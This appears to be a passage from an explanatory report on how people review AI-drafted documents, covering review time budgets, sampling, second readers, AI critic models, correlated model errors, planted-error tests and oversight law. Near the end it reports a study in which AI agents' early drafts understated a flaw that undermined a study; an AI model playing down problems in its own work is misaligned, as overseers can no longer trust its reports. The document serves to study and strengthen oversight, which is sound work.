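A cap on the reviewer's daily workload doesn't stop her colleagues from requesting more AI drafts than she can check. A manager can prevent this by limiting the number of drafts to what she can check in the review hours available.

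Suppose a client wants profiles of 30 competitors, each profile takes 40 minutes to check, and the reviewer has three six-hour days. She can check 27 profiles, or only 19 if each also needs 15 minutes of corrections. If the manager works this out before anyone uses a chatbot to write the profiles, he can offer the client 19 checked profiles, find a second reviewer or ask for a later deadline. He will find it much harder to hold back the 11 unchecked profiles once he has 30 polished ones.

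The calculation takes a few minutes, but it depends on an honest estimate. A manager who forgot to allow time for corrections would promise 27 profiles. He can avoid this by timing the check on two or three trial profiles. The budget also tends to fail at the end of a project, because review comes last and loses time to every earlier delay. If the drafts arrive a day late, he should drop a third of the profiles, or the reviewer will have to check all of them in two thirds of the time.

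### Checking a sample in full

The reviewer who had time for only nine of her twenty documents could check some thoroughly or all of them briefly. Which approach catches more errors depends largely on where the errors are visible. Suppose a firm issues 200 briefings a month, ten of which contain a serious error, and its reviewer has 40 hours to check them. If she spends 40 minutes on each of 60 briefings chosen at random and catches 70% of the errors in them, she will find about two of the ten.

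A reviewer who spends twelve minutes on every briefing might find four errors if they are visible on the page, such as percentages that don't match the figures beside them, but just one if finding them requires checking a source.

*Role of re-screening of cervical smears in internal quality control* (Baker, Melcher and Smith, 1995) reported that a quick second look at 117,890 slides that had passed as negative revealed far more missed cases than a full re-examination of a random 10%. The Welsh screening programme adopted a 60-second look at every slide that screeners had passed as normal or found inadequate, according to *Technological advances*. A quick look works for smears because a trained eye can pick out suspicious cells in a minute, but a minute's glance at a briefing can't reveal an omission in the same way.

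Either plan leaves most of the errors in the 200 briefings, and with the random sample, 140 briefings go out unchecked. The firm may accept that if an error costs $2,000, but nobody should accept it for medical advice. A sensible compromise is to check every high-stakes document in full and sample the rest. Similarly, the US rule on rechecking slides requires that the 10% of slides rechecked include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cancer. The laboratory must also finish rechecking those slides before it reports their results.

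As with the customer reviews, sampling finds common faults better than rare ones, so it works well for faults that share a cause. If 30 of the 200 briefings used last year's prices, a random sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer who spots it can then look for the rest. The sample has to be random, because a month's briefings can look better than they are if the reviewer picks the shortest ones or the author knows which ones the reviewer will pick.

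### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

A reviewer with plenty of time can still spend it agreeing with the draft. The remedy, as with summaries, is for her to read the sources and reach her own conclusion before she reads the AI's version.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order of work with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with help from an AI. Radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often and took no longer. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. But they agreed with the AI less whether it was right or wrong, so the method didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. It should therefore help most when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI, and it could do harm when she is less accurate.

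Checking in an office mainly takes reading time, and a reviewer with eight sixty-page reports can't read them all in a morning. She could at least read the conclusions and write one sentence saying what she would recommend. If nobody ever asks to see that sentence, she will probably stop writing it when she gets busy.

She also loses her independence if an AI has already chosen what she reads. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes a recently approved system that photographs Pap slides and assembles a gallery of relevant cells for the screener. The gallery saves a lot of searching, but a screener who begins with it sees the AI's selection first. So does an analyst who opens the council's evaluation with the chatbot's highlights already on it.

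### Adding a second reader

A second reader who knows someone has already checked the work catches less than one might expect. Cymek and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also happens when the first checker is a robot, in *Lean back or lean in?*. They analysed results from 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record where the students looked and for how long. Some students worked alone, while others believed an industrial robot had inspected the boards before them and saw its marks on the faults.

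The robot marked every fault in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about the same amount of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that the students working after the robot looked at the faults without properly taking them in. If so, a manager could not have detected the problem from logs of time spent or pages opened.

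The sample was small, the difference only just reached statistical significance, and the robot's inspection was simulated. The result is not a reason to drop second checks. The robot marked 91 of the 96 faults and the students found an average of 3.3 of the other five, so together they would have found about 98%, assuming the students kept the robot's correct marks. People working alone found around 80%. But the students added less than they could have. About 1.7 faults got past both checkers, twice as many as if the students had searched as well as they did alone.

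The same thing happens between people. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person could see that the first hardly ever made a mistake, that person checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who did the whole job alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means making less effort in a group than alone.

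Two readers are independent only if the second doesn't know what the first found, or even whether he passed the document. She also has to work from the sources herself, because if she relies on his notes she will miss whatever he left out. Some laboratories keep the two readings independent by doing the check first. In the procedure in *Liquid-Based Screening Tests Results*, a pathologist looked at each slide for up to a minute, and nobody used the result until a screener had finished the routine examination. At a Montreal hospital described in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most screeners spent only 15 to 30 minutes a day on such a first look at about 20 slides.

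Even readers who never speak to each other can miss the same things. Two analysts who have never seen a bus contract will probably both overlook a missing penalty clause. A cheaper second reader who knows transport may add more than a senior one who doesn't.

Suppose 5% of briefings contain a consequential error and the first reader catches 60% of them, leaving errors in 2% of briefings. A second 40-minute check costs $53 at $80 an hour. If the second reader works independently and also catches 60% of the remaining errors, the check saves money on average if a missed error costs more than about $4,400. If she relies on the first reader and catches only a quarter of what he missed, a missed error must cost more than about $10,700 for the check to save money.

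### Prompts, explanations and source links

Software design can encourage some of these habits. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before the suggestion appeared, while others had to request it or wait for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away, but they still followed some.

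Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. An employer may therefore get complaints about a prompt that works, while the staff who most need it benefit least. If a prompt appears on every document, staff could also start clicking through it out of habit, as people do with a coding agent's permission requests.

Explanations have a more mixed record. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out. For example, a highlighted route lets a person see at once whether it crosses a wall. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference because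 people could already check the answer easily.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a health innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI screened better than the group without it. The rationales made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve screening any further, and the researchers suspect that they led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

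*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the experiment, found the extra compliance on criteria that called for personal judgement. On these, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. The reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria. This fits the maze result. A screener can look up whether an entry has a working prototype, but has nothing to look up when GPT-4 writes that the idea isn't very original. People who clicked around more when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were also more likely to overrule it, though they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

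Links to sources give the reviewer something to look up. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with explanations that contradicted themselves. Polishing an explanation may therefore harm the reader if it hides contradictions.

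Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) coined the term "co-audit" for tools that help people double-check AI output, with spreadsheets as their main example. Such a tool might show the source passage for each claim or recalculate a total. Kelley and colleagues mention one interface that warns the writer, helps her verify the text, and supports a later audit. They write that proposed interfaces of this kind have often improved error detection, speed or users' opinion of the tool. The people they surveyed disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and responded better to guidance to check the results.

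These tools mostly help catch errors in what the text says, rather than omissions. In the library briefing, they could have caught the wrong percentage and the invented article, but not the omission of the building work. A link can also falsely reassure a reviewer if it leads to a real passage that doesn't support the claim, and reviewers who see a link beside every sentence may stop opening them.

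### What AI reviewers leave for the person

AI reviewers can find errors that people miss. OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code and tested it on programs with faults that people had inserted (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The model caught more of the faults than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many faults as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and it may not apply to work such as briefings, which are harder to test than code.

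The main weakness of using one model to check another is that both can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the checker from another supplier is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, and may become weaker as models improve.

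A checking tool is more independent of a chatbot if it relies on different evidence. A program that looks up each cited case in a court database can catch cases the chatbot invented, but it won't catch a real case that the chatbot has misdescribed.

An AI reviewer can also make the person's remaining work more effective. In the earlier example of 1,000 briefings, a second model flagged 125, of which 30 contained an error. At half an hour each, checking the flagged briefings takes 62.5 hours and checking a random 50 of the others takes 25, compared with 500 hours to check all 1,000. Errors are also more common among the flagged briefings, so a person who catches 60% of them finds one in about every seven briefings, instead of one in every 33 when checking everything. That gives her more reason to keep looking.

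She is most likely to lapse on the briefings that passed, because she knows that a usually reliable system has already checked them. Those briefings contain the errors that both models missed, and the random 50 would include only one or two of them. Mixing the 50 in with the flagged briefings, without telling her which are which, would put her in much the same position as the students who worked alone.

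The person also has to supply any relevant information that neither model has seen. If the client changed its question in a phone call and nobody wrote that down, both models will approve a briefing that answers the old question.

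## Judging whether a review was real

A firm can give a reviewer plenty of time, a second reader and good software and still not know whether she examines what she approves. It can rarely tell from the finished document, because a good draft looks the same whether or not she checked it, and the firm may not learn of errors in a bad draft for months.

Workers often let AI hide how they worked. *The Fabricated Front* analyses 1,250 short interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. Many resisted sending text that didn't sound like them or that they couldn't defend. They minded much less if an acceptable result hid their uncertainty or how little effort they had made. When AI could hide that they were unsure of something, 93% let it, and when it could hide how little effort the work had taken, 82% did. A language model classified the interviews, though its labels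 largely agreed with those of two people who each coded the same 50.

According to the paper, people hide what others can't detect. A colleague may notice an unfamiliar style, and software can flag AI text, but "there is no detector for effort that was not expended". One software developer finished a task in 16 minutes, didn't tell the employer, and kept the rest of the day for a long weekend. The developers there talked openly with one another about their tools but hid them from managers. Another worker, who edited AI-written reports, said they might add a grammatical error so that colleagues would know they were human. Managers therefore can't treat reported hours or small imperfections in the text as evidence that someone paid attention.

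### What review records can show

Records of the review itself are more useful, but each of the usual warning signs can have an innocent explanation.

| Record | Why it looks bad | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval four minutes after opening a 12,000-word report | At 240 words a minute, reading it takes 50 minutes | The reviewer had already read a printed copy or an earlier version |
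| No changes to the text | A careful reader usually finds something to correct | The draft was good, or the author made her corrections before submitting it |
| No rejections in 50 documents | She may approve everything | Few of the documents contained errors |
| No notes of sources opened | She may have read only the draft | She knows the sources well or keeps her notes elsewhere |

Review time is most informative when it is very short. In four minutes, the reviewer could read about 960 words, or 8% of the report, so she can't have read all of it in that sitting. The manager can ask which version she read and when. A long review time is weaker evidence that she read the report, because the software may keep counting while she is at lunch. She may also pay attention the whole time and still miss errors. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot spent about as long as the students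 who worked alone, but found fewer of the faults the robot had missed.

Counting edits has a similar weakness. Some of the doctors who received AI-drafted replies to patients edited the text but left the error in. A reviewer who knows her manager counts edits can also reword a few sentences without opening a source.

A low rejection rate means little unless the manager knows how many documents were bad. Suppose 2% of documents contain a serious error and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors. She then has a 55% chance of finding nothing to reject in 50 documents. If 20% of documents contained an error, the chance would be about 0.2%, and a record of no rejections would be alarming. To tell which case applies, the manager needs someone else to check a random sample of the documents the reviewer approved.

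*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals in this way. It also recommends that reviewers give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI. If a form asks for reasons only when someone rejects a document, approving is less work than rejecting. The reason has to be specific enough to check. "Compared the subsidy with page 12 of the committee report" gives the manager something to look up, while "reviewed and approved" does not. Since a chatbot could write either one, he should check a few of the reasons against the documents they cite.

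Firms can also record when people find errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track whether defects in AI-generated work are found during review, after review but before release, or after release. If a consultancy's reviewers find 30 errors in a quarter and clients report another 10, the reviewers caught at most 75%. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors go unnoticed.

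### Planting known errors

A manager can measure the catch rate more directly with seeded errors, known mistakes planted in the material before the review. Suppose the consultancy plants 20 errors in a batch of briefings and the reviewer finds 12 of them, a catch rate of 60%. She also finds 30 genuine errors. If she catches genuine errors at the same rate, the batch contained about 50 of them (30 ÷ 0.6), and about 20 genuine errors remain.

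Twenty seeded errors give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 could plausibly have a long-run catch rate from 39% to 78%, which would put the number of genuine errors between 38 and 78. If she found 60 of 100, the range would narrow to between 50% and 69%, or about 43 to 60 genuine errors.

The estimate also assumes that seeded and genuine errors are equally hard to find. Changed figures are the easiest errors to plant, and a reviewer may be better at finding them than at finding omissions. If she catches 60% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the genuine ones, the batch contained 75 genuine errors, and 45 remain. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, warn that such tests measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that were planted. The consultancy could make its test more realistic by reusing errors that clients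 reported last year. It could also plant an omission by deleting a fact the client needs.

Gan and Gan also recommend recording false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected every document would have a perfect catch rate. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 documents with a seeded error and 100 without.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed documents flagged | 60% | 80% |
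| Sound documents flagged | 5% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The last row is a standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart:

d′ = z(share of flawed documents flagged) − z(share of sound documents flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The second reviewer is worse at telling flawed documents from sound ones, but she catches more errors because she needs less evidence to flag a document. She may still be the better choice for reviewing medical advice, where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

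In Gan and Gan's worked example, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 with 200 documents. A test of that size can tell these two reviewers apart but would miss a slight decline in either. At half an hour per document, it also takes 100 hours, so a small firm would have to combine results from several reviewers or spread the test over a year.

People may look harder when they know someone is testing them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which sets out a procedure for checking scientific work, compares a neutral request with an explicit request for an audit. A firm could similarly compare how its reviewers perform with and without warning. If they catch 80% of planted errors during an announced test and 50% in an ordinary week, the second figure is the one that matters. Even an unannounced test may overstate the usual catch rate, because planting errors makes them more common and people search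 more thoroughly when there is more to find. The firm could plant only a few errors each month and tell its staff in advance that it does this, but not when. It must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before a document goes out.

Reviewers who normally use an AI checker also need a test without it, because a catch rate measured only with the tool running wouldn't show a decline in their unaided performance. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain the drop.

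Few offices test their reviewers, but some industries have to test their staff. In the US, a nuclear reactor operator must pass an operating test every year and work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could similarly require people who check AI output to do a minimum amount of checking unaided and take a regular test.

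### Comparing two readers

Two readers can estimate how many errors remain without anyone planting errors. Suppose two analysts check the same report separately, and the first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The first analyst caught 16 of the second's 20 errors, or 80%. If he caught 80% of all the errors, the report contains about 30 (24 ÷ 0.8). Together they found 28 different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

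The calculation works only if each analyst is just as likely to find an error the other found as one the other missed. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to find than others. Suppose the report also has ten omissions that neither analyst could notice because both lacked the same background document. It then contains 40 errors, but the analysts' lists are unchanged, so the estimate is still 30. They would think two errors remained when there were twelve. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

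Copying has the same effect. If the second analyst looked at the first one's notes and 19 of the 20 errors she found matched his, the estimate would fall to about 25, and the report would seem cleaner because she had been less independent. The estimate can be too high if the analysts divide the work. If one checks mostly figures and the other mostly legal terms, they may find only eight errors in common, which gives an estimate of 60.

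A second full reading doubles the work of reviewing, but it finds real errors that the firm can correct. A consultancy could use it on a few reports each quarter to learn how many errors a single reader usually misses.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Laws on human review mostly describe the reviewer's position and powers and don't set a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to Gan and Gan, it requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

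These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Data protection law already applies to a narrow set of decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to this rule. The UK's version now defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement".

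The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It says a token gesture or rubber stamp isn't enough. In earlier guidance, it said reviewers should not "routinely" apply the automated recommendation and should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors.

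If a recruiter spent an hour confirming 200 of an AI system's recommendations to reject applicants, she would have an average of 18 seconds for each one. Her power to overrule the system would not help the employer much in showing that the review was real if she never had time to read an application. The employer would have a much better case if she had ten minutes for each application, read it, and sometimes invited people the system had recommended rejecting.

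Even organisations that want to comply may find the test hard to apply. The ICO's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the final version as forthcoming in November.

Most office drafting falls under neither law. A market report or a briefing on a bus contract isn't a decision about a particular person, and a chatbot that helps write it isn't normally a high-risk system. A firm could approve hundreds of such documents unread without breaching either law, though it might breach a contract or a professional duty. The EU's labelling rule sets a separate test of human review for published news. For everything else, the employer has to decide what counts as a real review.

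### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that strengthening weak human review, the usual response of legal scholars and policymakers, can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents, mostly laws or proposed laws, on how people should oversee government algorithms. These algorithms predict, for example, whether a defendant will be arrested again or whether a family needs investigating.

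Green's first objection is that the evidence doesn't support policies that call for human oversight. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, an agency's staff have to correct a system that the agency adopted because it outperforms them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often overruled risk scores, but typically made decisions worse by detaining people the algorithm had recommended releasing. Many policies call for "meaningful" oversight, but Green found none that defined it.

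Green is also sceptical of using the override rate as a test. Some regulators have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. But a reviewer of an accurate system should nearly always agree with it, and pressure to disagree may lead her to overrule good advice. He argues that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

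Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If it can't change any, the court has no reason to use it.

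Oversight also gives institutions someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have done more, but they hadn't chosen the system. Like Elish, Green thinks blaming the overseers lets the people who made the larger decisions escape responsibility.

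He therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to approve. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, no matter how well people oversaw them.

### Evidence that review can prevent errors

Green's argument is stronger for predictions about people than for office documents, because an assistant can look up a subsidy in a committee report but nobody can look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A reviewer with the sources, enough time and the authority to stop a document meets these conditions much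 better than a police officer with a blurred photograph.

Green himself cites a study in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania. He also says it is an open empirical question how much oversight could achieve if it were improved, and he considers it promising to have people decide before they see the algorithm's answer.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which AI agents carried out complete social science studies. In one version, the agents worked without human approval and wrote their own code to process the data. In the other, fixed programs processed the data, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method and finally publication. Expert reviewers who didn't know which version they were judging found critical failures in 72% of the studies from the first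 version and 16% of those from the second.

Human review can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the fixed programs changed too. A smaller experiment tested their effects separately. With the fixed programs in place, human approval reduced failures from 35% of runs to 20%. Without them, it reduced failures from 70% to 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs. Across both comparisons, failures fell from 21 of 40 runs to 13 of 40, which is encouraging but could be chance. Zhu and colleagues also didn't record how long the researchers spent on each decision, so the experiment can't show how much time a useful review takes.

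One of their cases shows more clearly what the human added. The AI agents had proposed a study of how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. A statistical test showed that the rural and urban groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. Early AI drafts understated the problem, but the researcher refused to approve the study for publication. The researcher could do so because they had the test result and understood it, and because the process stopped until someone decided.

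*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a test in which two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of human review, 39.2% and 29.6%, to reach the same reliability. An employer therefore can't use accuracy alone to work out how much review a system needs.

Measuring reviewers' performance also answers part of Green's objection about blame. The doctors in the patient-message experiment caught about 30% of the errors in AI-drafted replies. If a hospital ran a similar test, got the same result and changed nothing, it could no longer assume that its doctors catch nearly everything or describe their approval as a reliable safeguard. It would share the blame for the next harmful reply with the doctor who sent it.
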